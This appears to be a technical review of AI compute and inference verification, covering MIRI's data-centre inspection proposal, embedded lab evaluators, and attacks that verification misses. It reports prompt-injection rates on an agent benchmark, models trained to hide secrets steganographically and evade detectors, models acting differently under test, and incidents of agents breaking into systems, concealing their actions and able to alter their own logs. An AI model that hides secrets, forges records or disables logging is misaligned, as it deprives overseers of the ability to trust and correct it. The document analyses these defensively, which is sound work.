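*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a way for two rival governments to check each other's data centres. Unlike auditors of companies, the governments can't turn to courts or to inspectors with legal powers, and each may suspect the other's inspectors of spying. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its author, Cankaya, asks experts to point out mistakes.

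The agreement might allow only approved models, for example, and ban uses such as fraud or help with biological weapons. In the proposed system, the inspected state owns the data centre and the inspecting state wants evidence about it:

1. Devices called network taps copy all traffic entering or leaving a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips. They hash the traffic without interpreting it.
2. The hashes leave the building through an optical fibre that a splitter divides, so both states receive them. The inspected state recalculates them to confirm that the taps sent nothing else.
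3. The inspected state keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of what it claims each part contains.
4. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random. The inspected state loads the matching traffic into an isolated auditing room inside its own data centre.
5. At least three separately built computer systems in the room check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the model and look for violations. Each state trusts one of the systems, and a third party trusts another.
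6. If the systems agree, a very short result leaves the room, and both states see it.

Traffic that is missing or does not match its hash counts as a failed challenge. The rerun can reproduce the original rounding if the inspected state recorded details such as batch sizes.

Cankaya avoids enclaves because neither state would trust chips that the other could have tampered with. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In this design, each state has to trust only its own small computer, which can use a fast but untrusted AI chip to rerun the model. The small computer gives the chip the inputs but not the claimed output, so a compromised chip can't pass the check by repeating it. The only parts both states have to inspect are simple ones, such as fibre splitters and enclosures.

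If 0.1% of the workloads violate the rules, the inspecting state has a 95% chance of catching at least one violation with 3,000 random checks, provided a check always recognises a violation. Software can easily check whether a model is on the approved list, but identifying what somebody used it for requires judgement. If the software recognised only half of the banned uses, the chance would fall to 78%.

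False alarms could be just as damaging. If 0.1% of honest workloads failed a check because of a bug or a hardware fault, 3,000 checks would produce about three failures. These could lead to accusations against an honest state, and a state that was cheating could blame its violations on the same kinds of faults. Cankaya leaves largely open how to tell these cases apart.

The draft raises several other unsolved problems:

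- Much of the traffic has nothing to do with answering requests, such as file transfers and administrators' sessions. Nobody knows how much of it a recomputation could account for.
- The inspected state could smuggle data past the taps with radio signals or through power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold such leaks below kilobits per second, but not to stop them. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but the same channel could carry nearly 60 tokens of text every second.
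- Monitoring training requires taps around a much larger group of chips, or on far faster internal links.
- The two states would have to agree on how to install and power the equipment securely, and where the inspecting state's own receiver should be.

Zero-knowledge proofs are Cankaya's backup plan, because they would make the auditing room unnecessary. Anthropic also suggests they could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. At FlashProve's speed, 3,000 proofs of short requests would take one GPU less than eight hours. But the proofs would show only that approved models produced the sampled responses. The states would still need the taps to check whether the chips did any undeclared work.

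Researchers disagree about how much to focus on inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that proof that chips run only approved models could support a worldwide pause on training. Checking the training itself is harder, but would let some of it continue. Neither kind of check is ready yet. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause agreed today would probably require shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

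### How outside evaluators work in late 2026

Present audits of AI companies rely mainly on people. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six evaluators use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though it can require redactions.

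In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers can't check how well the evidence supports the conclusions. Redaction was less of a problem in METR's earlier review of four companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

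OpenAI followed on November 16 with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Transluce has published its terms with OpenAI in detail. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also review selected internal tests and a large number of past transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about unreleased models, but the OpenAI board's safety committee will receive the full report. Transluce takes no payment and will disclose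 which requests OpenAI refused.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of what the company promised. Chief executive Sam Altman had pledged employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but makes the same criticism. He finds it plausible that the programme meets OpenAI's separate commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

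Companies that signed the accord pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic signed it and cited this pledge when it announced METR's access.

None of these arrangements appears to require cryptographic evidence. Transluce's published terms include no commitments, proofs or attestations, and a pledge to work with an auditor leaves open what the auditor will receive. Evaluators therefore take several things on trust that the methods in earlier sections could help check:

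| What the company provides | What the evaluator takes on trust | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a named model | That staff or customers use the same model | Weight commitment, with proofs of sampled responses |
| Transcripts of past runs | That nobody edited or removed any | Hashes published when the runs took place |
| Internal test results | That the company did not select the best runs | Commitment to the test plan beforehand |
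| Assurances after the evaluators leave | That the model and its safeguards stay the same | New commitments for each version, in a public log |

### The case for access and the case for both

A proof can only establish a claim that someone has already stated precisely. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many important risks don't take that form. A model may do damage inside the company long before its release, and the danger may depend on how staff monitor it and respond to warnings. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A proof that the tested and served models have identical weights would not rule this out, because the same weights can produce both behaviours.

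Apollo Research points to the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The problem arose well before the final version of the model, so testing that version could not have caught it. Auditors on site can read internal discussions, follow up on anything odd and ask for documents they had not known about beforehand. They can also start immediately, while FlashProve is still a prototype.

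Evaluators' access lasts only as long as the company allows it, and outsiders have to trust the evaluators' account of evidence that outsiders can't see. Cryptographic evidence could reduce both problems with little effort. For example, METR could publish a salted hash of every document it read that Anthropic withheld from the public. If a court or regulator later obtained the documents, it could confirm that they were the ones METR had read.

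Evaluators with access to the company's servers can confirm which product a weight commitment belongs to, something a proof cannot show. Customers could then use proofs to check responses after the evaluators leave.

The same combination would help auditors check transcripts. If OpenAI published a Merkle root over each day's transcripts, it could not secretly rewrite unfavorable ones before Transluce chose which to read. The root would not reveal a run that OpenAI had never recorded, but an on-site evaluator might hear about it from the person who ran it.

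## Attacks that verification does not cover

Each check on the coding agent's run works against some attackers but not others. In the table, "stopped" means the agent never acts on the false response, "detected later" means an auditor can find the problem afterwards, and "untouched" means the check passes despite the attack. Each result depends on the condition or reason beside it.

| Attacker | Signed response | Proof of computation | Recomputation | Attested hardware | Linked, published records |
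|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay that rewrites a command | Stopped, if the client did not get the key from the relay | Detected later, if someone checks the proof against the response received | Detected later, if the original word was not a near tie | Stopped, if the relay runs examined code | Detected later, if the provider and tool server both keep records |
| Provider that substitutes a model | Untouched: it signs either model's answer | Detected later, if the commitment belongs to the advertised model | Detected later, if the checker has the real weights | Stopped, if the attestation covers the weights | Untouched: the records hold what it signed |
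| Provider that changes one answer | Untouched: it signs the changed answer | Detected later, if the proof covers every token | Detected later, if the checker knows the seed | Stopped, if the enclave signs the answer | Untouched, unless it made the change after publication |
| Thief of the provider's signing key | Untouched, until the provider revokes the key | Detected later, if someone asks for a proof | Detected later, if the checker knows the seed | Stopped, if the hardware's own keys are safe | Detected later, if the provider looks for entries it did not make |
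| Owner of the hardware | Untouched, if the signing key is on the machine | Detected later, if the verifier has no bugs | Detected later, if the checker uses another machine | Untouched, if the owner can open the machine | Detected later, if the owner edits records already published |
| Provider and relay together | Untouched: the provider signs what the relay wants | Detected later, if the proof covers the client's own request | Detected later, if the checker works for neither | Stopped, if neither can open the machine | Untouched: both can keep the same false record |

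A sampled proof gives similar results when most of the computation is false, but it usually misses a single changed word.

### Stolen keys and colluding parties

Someone who steals the provider's private key can sign any command, and the signature will be as valid as a genuine one. In May 2026, attackers did something similar to publishers on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Many npm packages come with a signed statement of which build system produced them. SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for these statements, explains that the attackers took a signing token from a build machine's memory. The resulting statements were indistinguishable from real ones. The attackers compromised 84 files across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web-development libraries, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages.

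These tokens expire quickly, but the attackers used theirs while it was still valid. Several reports described the statements as meeting SLSA Level 3, which requires builds to be isolated from one another. The SLSA project disputes this because the build platform did not meet the isolation requirements, but a customer checking the signature would have seen the same result either way.

Public logs can expose a thief if the provider regularly searches them for signatures it did not make and clients reject unlogged signatures. But a coding agent runs a command within seconds. If the provider searches the log once an hour, the thief has up to an hour before anyone notices.

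Collusion defeats any design that relies on two parties being independent. A client and a notary can invent a TLS session together, and two providers that return the same false answer will pass a comparison. Using parties with opposing interests makes this less likely, but the auditor can't confirm their independence from the records. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of controlling each of two providers. If the risks are independent, the chance that the attacker controls both is 0.01%. If both providers rent machines from a cloud company that the attacker has a 0.5% chance of controlling, the joint chance is at least 0.5%, or 50 times as high.

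### Genuine output that does harm

Suppose the agent's install command had correctly spelled the name of one of the malicious TanStack packages. The provider's signature would verify, a proof would show that the committed model wrote the command, and the tool server's receipt would show that it ran unchanged. The package's own signed statement would verify too. Every check would be correct, but the package would still steal the company's data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports an explanation from the security company StepSecurity that such a statement identifies the build pipeline but doesn't show that the pipeline behaved as intended.

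Models also produce harmful output without an attacker. In the Django runs by Luo and colleagues, some untampered runs failed the security test. A proof for one of those responses would confirm that the model wrote the insecure code.

The remedy is to test the output independently of its origin. The company can run new code in a sandbox, scan it for known weaknesses, and refuse package versions released in the last few days, which gives researchers time to find malware. Each of these measures has gaps. Malicious code may do nothing harmful in a sandbox, and a waiting period also delays urgent security fixes.

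### Models built to pass the audit

A weight commitment fixes a model but does not show that the model is safe. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe how an insurer could pass an accuracy audit with a model that denies almost every claim. The insurer needs to know the auditor's test cases in advance:

1. It puts the test cases in its training data with the correct answers.
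2. Around each one it adds slightly altered copies labelled "deny". For a valid claim of $1,000, it might add claims of $999 and $1,001.
3. It trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases with a series of simple questions, until the tree fits all the data.

The tree approves a claim only if it almost exactly matches an approved test case. The insurer can then truthfully prove that it trained the committed model correctly and that the model passed the test. In one experiment, such a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. Six of the nine published audit systems that Luck and colleagues reviewed were at least partly vulnerable.

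Comparing the training data with the audit data doesn't solve the problem, because the insurer can add more copies of the test cases until the two sets look alike statistically. The remedy is to draw fresh test cases after the provider commits to the model, and not reuse them once the provider has seen them. Fresh tests expose a model that is usually wrong, but they will probably miss a backdoor that only a rare phrase activates. If one request in a million contains the phrase, 3,000 random tests have a 0.3% chance of including it.

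Fresh test cases also don't help when the attack doesn't depend on the test. Luck and colleagues give an example from differential privacy, a way of training that adds enough random noise to hide any one person's influence on the model. If the provider puts ten copies of a person's record in the training data, a proof that it followed the training procedure would still verify, but that person's influence can be about ten times what the noise was meant to hide.

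*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes another attack, which makes a model look larger than it is. Each layer of a typical language model adds a correction *f*(*x*) to its input *x*, so if the weights that produce the correction are all zero, the layer returns *x* unchanged. A provider can take a six-layer model, add six of these empty layers and commit to all twelve. It then runs only the original six for customers, because the full model would give the same answers. The proofs cover all twelve layers and pass verification. A second method makes the model wider by storing every internal value twice.

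The researchers applied both methods together to a small model and compared the resulting hollow model with a genuine model of the declared size. The hollow model was as fast as the small model inside it, while the genuine model took 2.4 times as long to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to write a response. Producing a proof for the hollow model took 4.8 times as long as for the small model, but a provider that rarely has to produce proofs would still save money.

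Requiring a proof that the weights are not zero would not prevent the attack, because other weights could have the same effect. However, a hollow model performs only as well as the small model inside it, so an evaluation under the same commitment would measure its true quality. The paper's reviewers doubted that providers have much to gain, since customers might notice a large exaggeration of the model's size and a small one would save little. Rules and prices that depend on a model's size are more vulnerable to the attack.

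### False inputs and injected instructions

A proof does not check whether the input is trustworthy. Suppose the coding agent reads a public bug report that says the build will work after installing a certain package, and the package is malicious. If the model follows the advice and outputs the install command, the proof is still valid, because it shows only that this model produces this command when given this text.

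Luo and colleagues measured how often such instructions work on the Agent Security Bench, a set of tasks for agents in ten roles. When they hid instructions in the results that tools returned, the attack succeeded in 28.1% of tasks on average. The rate ranged from 8.1% for GLM-5.1 to 46.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models wrote these harmful actions themselves, so provider signatures on them would have passed verification.

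The company can reduce this risk by recording where each part of the input came from. If tool servers sign their results and name the source, the agent can ask for approval before running a command based on public text, and the auditor can later find the injected sentence. But a signature doesn't make the contents true, and attackers can write in trusted places, such as the company's own bug tracker. The model also processes all its input together, so it may be hard to tell which part led to a command.

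### Choosing among genuine answers

Suppose a provider also sells web hosting, and its model recommends that service in 5% of answers to a certain question. The provider can generate several answers and send the one it prefers. With *n* attempts, the chance that at least one answer recommends the service is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 64% for 20 attempts and 95% for 60. The committed model did generate the answer that the provider sends, so a proof of it verifies. Song states that FlashProve-Next's guarantees do not cover this attack.

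Published randomness can prevent it if the parties act in this order:

1. The client sends a request with a nonce, and the provider signs a hash of both.
2. A public source publishes a random value that nobody could have predicted.
3. Both sides compute the seed by hashing the signed request and the public value together.

The seed then determines a single answer. Lim and Yong use a public value in a similar way to choose which parts of a computation to check. In one test, they looked for a different value that would have selected other parts, and the verifier rejected the proof under that value.

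A verifiable random function is a faster option. It lets the holder of a secret key turn an input into a random-looking value and prove that the value is correct. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) points out two weaknesses. The same input always gives the same value, so someone who can vary the input can compute many values and submit the best one. The key holder can also collude with whoever chooses the input. The paper instead bases each random draw on the hash of a blockchain's latest block, which is unpredictable beforehand and public afterwards.

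Even with a public value, the provider must not be able to change the input after seeing that value. Otherwise, it could add a space to its hidden system prompt and get a different answer under the same seed. It could also look at the answer, report a server error and wait for the client to try again with a new nonce. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require that retries be limited and recorded. For servers that an attacker may control, they also propose a separate trusted system that releases the randomness for each token only after the server has fixed the previous one. This prevents the server from looking ahead, but requires it to contact the other system for every token.

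Customers can choose among answers too. A company could ask 20 times whether a code change is safe and keep only the one signed answer that approves it. Numbering requests in a public log would reveal the other 19, unless the company used a different account for each request.

### Copied secrets

A relay that copies a password and changes nothing leaves every hash and signature valid. No test of transit integrity would have detected the credential theft found in the survey of 428 relays. Luo and colleagues treat such theft as a separate problem from tampering, and it needs a different remedy, encryption.

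Either the agent and the provider encrypt the messages between themselves, or the relay handles them inside an enclave, as in AEGIS. Xie and colleagues define the resulting protection to mean that the operator cannot tell two messages apart if they produce the same lengths, timing, token counts and other visible details. Without padding, the size of an encrypted one-word answer could reveal the decision, because "approve" has seven letters and "deny" has four.

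Encryption also doesn't hide the request from the provider, which has to read it. The safest course is to keep passwords out of requests, or to give the agent credentials that expire quickly and allow only what the task needs. The agent may still pick up a secret by accident, for example from a log file that a tool returns.

Zero-knowledge proofs limit what the proof reveals, but the machine that produces the proof can still leak information. *ZKCache* (2026) describes an attack by another program on the same machine that shares only the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, with the prover. The program watches how the prover uses the cache and tries to work out the private model's architecture. A provider can avoid this by running the prover on a machine it shares with nobody, but this costs more.

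### Messages hidden in ordinary text

An attacker who controls a provider's server can hide information in the choice of words. Recomputation limits how much, but can't reduce the amount to zero as long as responses from honest servers also vary slightly. What remains is a greater risk for small secrets than for large ones. In tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, an attacker who knew the seed sent about 0.03 bits per token through Qwen3-30B-A3B without detection. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 260 trillion tokens, not much less than OpenRouter handles in a month. Sending a 256-bit key would take about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 responses of average length in their test.

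Cankaya demonstrated exact recomputation, which stops an attacker from blaming a mismatch on rounding. But an attacker who can choose the seed can still pick among genuine responses.

The model itself can also be the source of the leak. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) considers a model trained to encode secrets from its prompts in normal-looking answers. The attacker needs only the answers that the company later publishes, not access to its network. Recomputing such an answer would give an exact match, because encoding the secret is part of what the model computes.

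*Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) trained five open models to hide 32-bit secrets in this way. Earlier research had found that a simple detector could recognise such models from their internal values. After further training against the detector, the models still leaked secrets, but the detector found little more in them than in unaltered models. Comparing an open model's weights with the original publisher's commitment can reveal tampering after release, but it doesn't help if that publisher is the attacker.

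### Refused service

A relay that can't forge signatures can still drop messages. The client notices the missing response, but the relay can change the outcome by choosing which responses to drop. Suppose the agent asks whether a code change is safe, and the model would answer "deny" nine times out of ten and "approve" otherwise. The relay drops every "deny" and reports a network error. If the agent keeps retrying with a new seed, it will receive a genuine, signed "approve" after ten attempts on average. If the agent stops after three attempts, the relay still succeeds 27% of the time.

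Reusing the same seed for a retry would prevent this, because the answer would stay the same. Encryption would also make it harder for the relay to know which responses to drop. Neither measure helps against a relay that blocks everything until the company switches off verification to get its agents working again. The company needs a second route to the provider, and it should treat repeated failures as a possible attack even though ordinary outages look the same.

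### Faults in the checker

Proof systems promise that a false statement will almost never pass, but a bug in the verifier can break that promise completely. In 2026, researchers and thieves found several such bugs in systems that protect cryptocurrency:

- OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk’s PLONK* (2026) describes a verifier that used four values from the prover without checking them against trusted commitments. An attacker could have proved any false statement and created unlimited coins.
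- Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026) reports that FoomCash lost $2.26 million because its verifier used the same value for two settings that have to differ. Attackers forged proofs repeatedly until others stepped in to stop them. Another service, Veil Cash, had made the same mistake.
- Rekt News' *Default Settings* reports that OtterSec found one type of fault in six independent proof systems. It affected the Fiat–Shamir step. If the software leaves one of the prover's claims out of the hash, the prover can choose that claim after seeing the question.

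Proofs of AI computation can have similar faults. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the many small checks that proof systems for AI models perform on intermediate values. One of these checks confirms that the remainder in a division is smaller than the divisor. Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3 with remainder 2. Without the check, a prover could claim 1 with remainder 12, because 1 × 5 + 12 also equals 17.

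Developers have good reason to remove redundant checks. In the tests, up to 48.7% of the checks in a proof were redundant, and removing them cut proving time by up to 72.8%. But two checks can each be redundant only because of the other. If *x* + *y* = 10, a check that *x* is between 0 and 10 guarantees the same for *y*, and vice versa. Removing either check alone is safe, but removing both would let a prover use *x* = 1,000 and *y* = −990. The researchers' tool records the reason for each removal and rejects such circular reasoning.

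Machine-checked mathematical proofs can rule out some of these faults, but they would not have helped FoomCash if the error lay only in the deployed program's settings. Running two verifiers from different teams would catch many bugs, but separate teams can make the same mistake, as happened with the six systems that had the same Fiat–Shamir fault.

### Clients that check the wrong thing or nothing

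Verification gives no protection if the verifier has the wrong key, so the shim in sign-c must not get the provider's key through the relay. Many users will also not verify responses at all. Because the shim in sign-c signs the agent's requests, a relay can recognise customers who use it. The relay could leave their commands unaltered and rewrite only those sent to everyone else, and reports from the customers who verify would make it look trustworthy. Agent programs could prevent this by verifying every response by default and refusing to run unsigned commands. However, no large provider currently signs its ordinary responses, so an agent with that rule would refuse every command from their models.

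Readers may also take "verified" to mean more than the check establishes. Gong and colleagues quote the hardware-wallet maker Ledger and the market-data site CoinGecko, which both say that proofs of AI computation include details of a model's size. A declared size can mislead, as the hollow models show. After the TanStack attack, the SANS Internet Storm Center warned that "has provenance" no longer means "not malicious". A signed record of origin never guaranteed that, but many users had evidently assumed it did.

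Software can help by stating exactly what was verified, because a message such as "The provider signed this command in answer to this request" is harder to misread than a green tick. But people who see the message hundreds of times a day will probably stop reading it, and a reviewer who trusts it may check the code less carefully.

### Agents that can alter their own records

The agent itself can also be the attacker. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) covers OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had tampered with company systems and in some cases tried to conceal their behaviour.

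In the running example, the agent signs the records of its own requests and runs commands on the developer's machine, which also holds the shim and its pinned key. An agent trying to hide an action could sign a false record, replace the pinned key or stop the logging program. The provider's signature would still prove what the model returned, but it would not reveal commands the agent ran without logging them.

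The remedy is to keep the keys and logs where the agent's commands can't reach them. A separate machine can record the agent's traffic, sign the records and send their hashes to outsiders. Rinberg and colleagues propose storing such hashes in several independent ledgers, so that an attacker would have to break into many systems at once to alter old records. Records published before the agent began misbehaving would remain reliable.

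The separate logging machine still does not record any action that bypasses it. A coding agent with an administrator's password may also be able to access the machine, so the company should give control of it to staff who do not run the agent and keep its passwords out of every file the agent can read.
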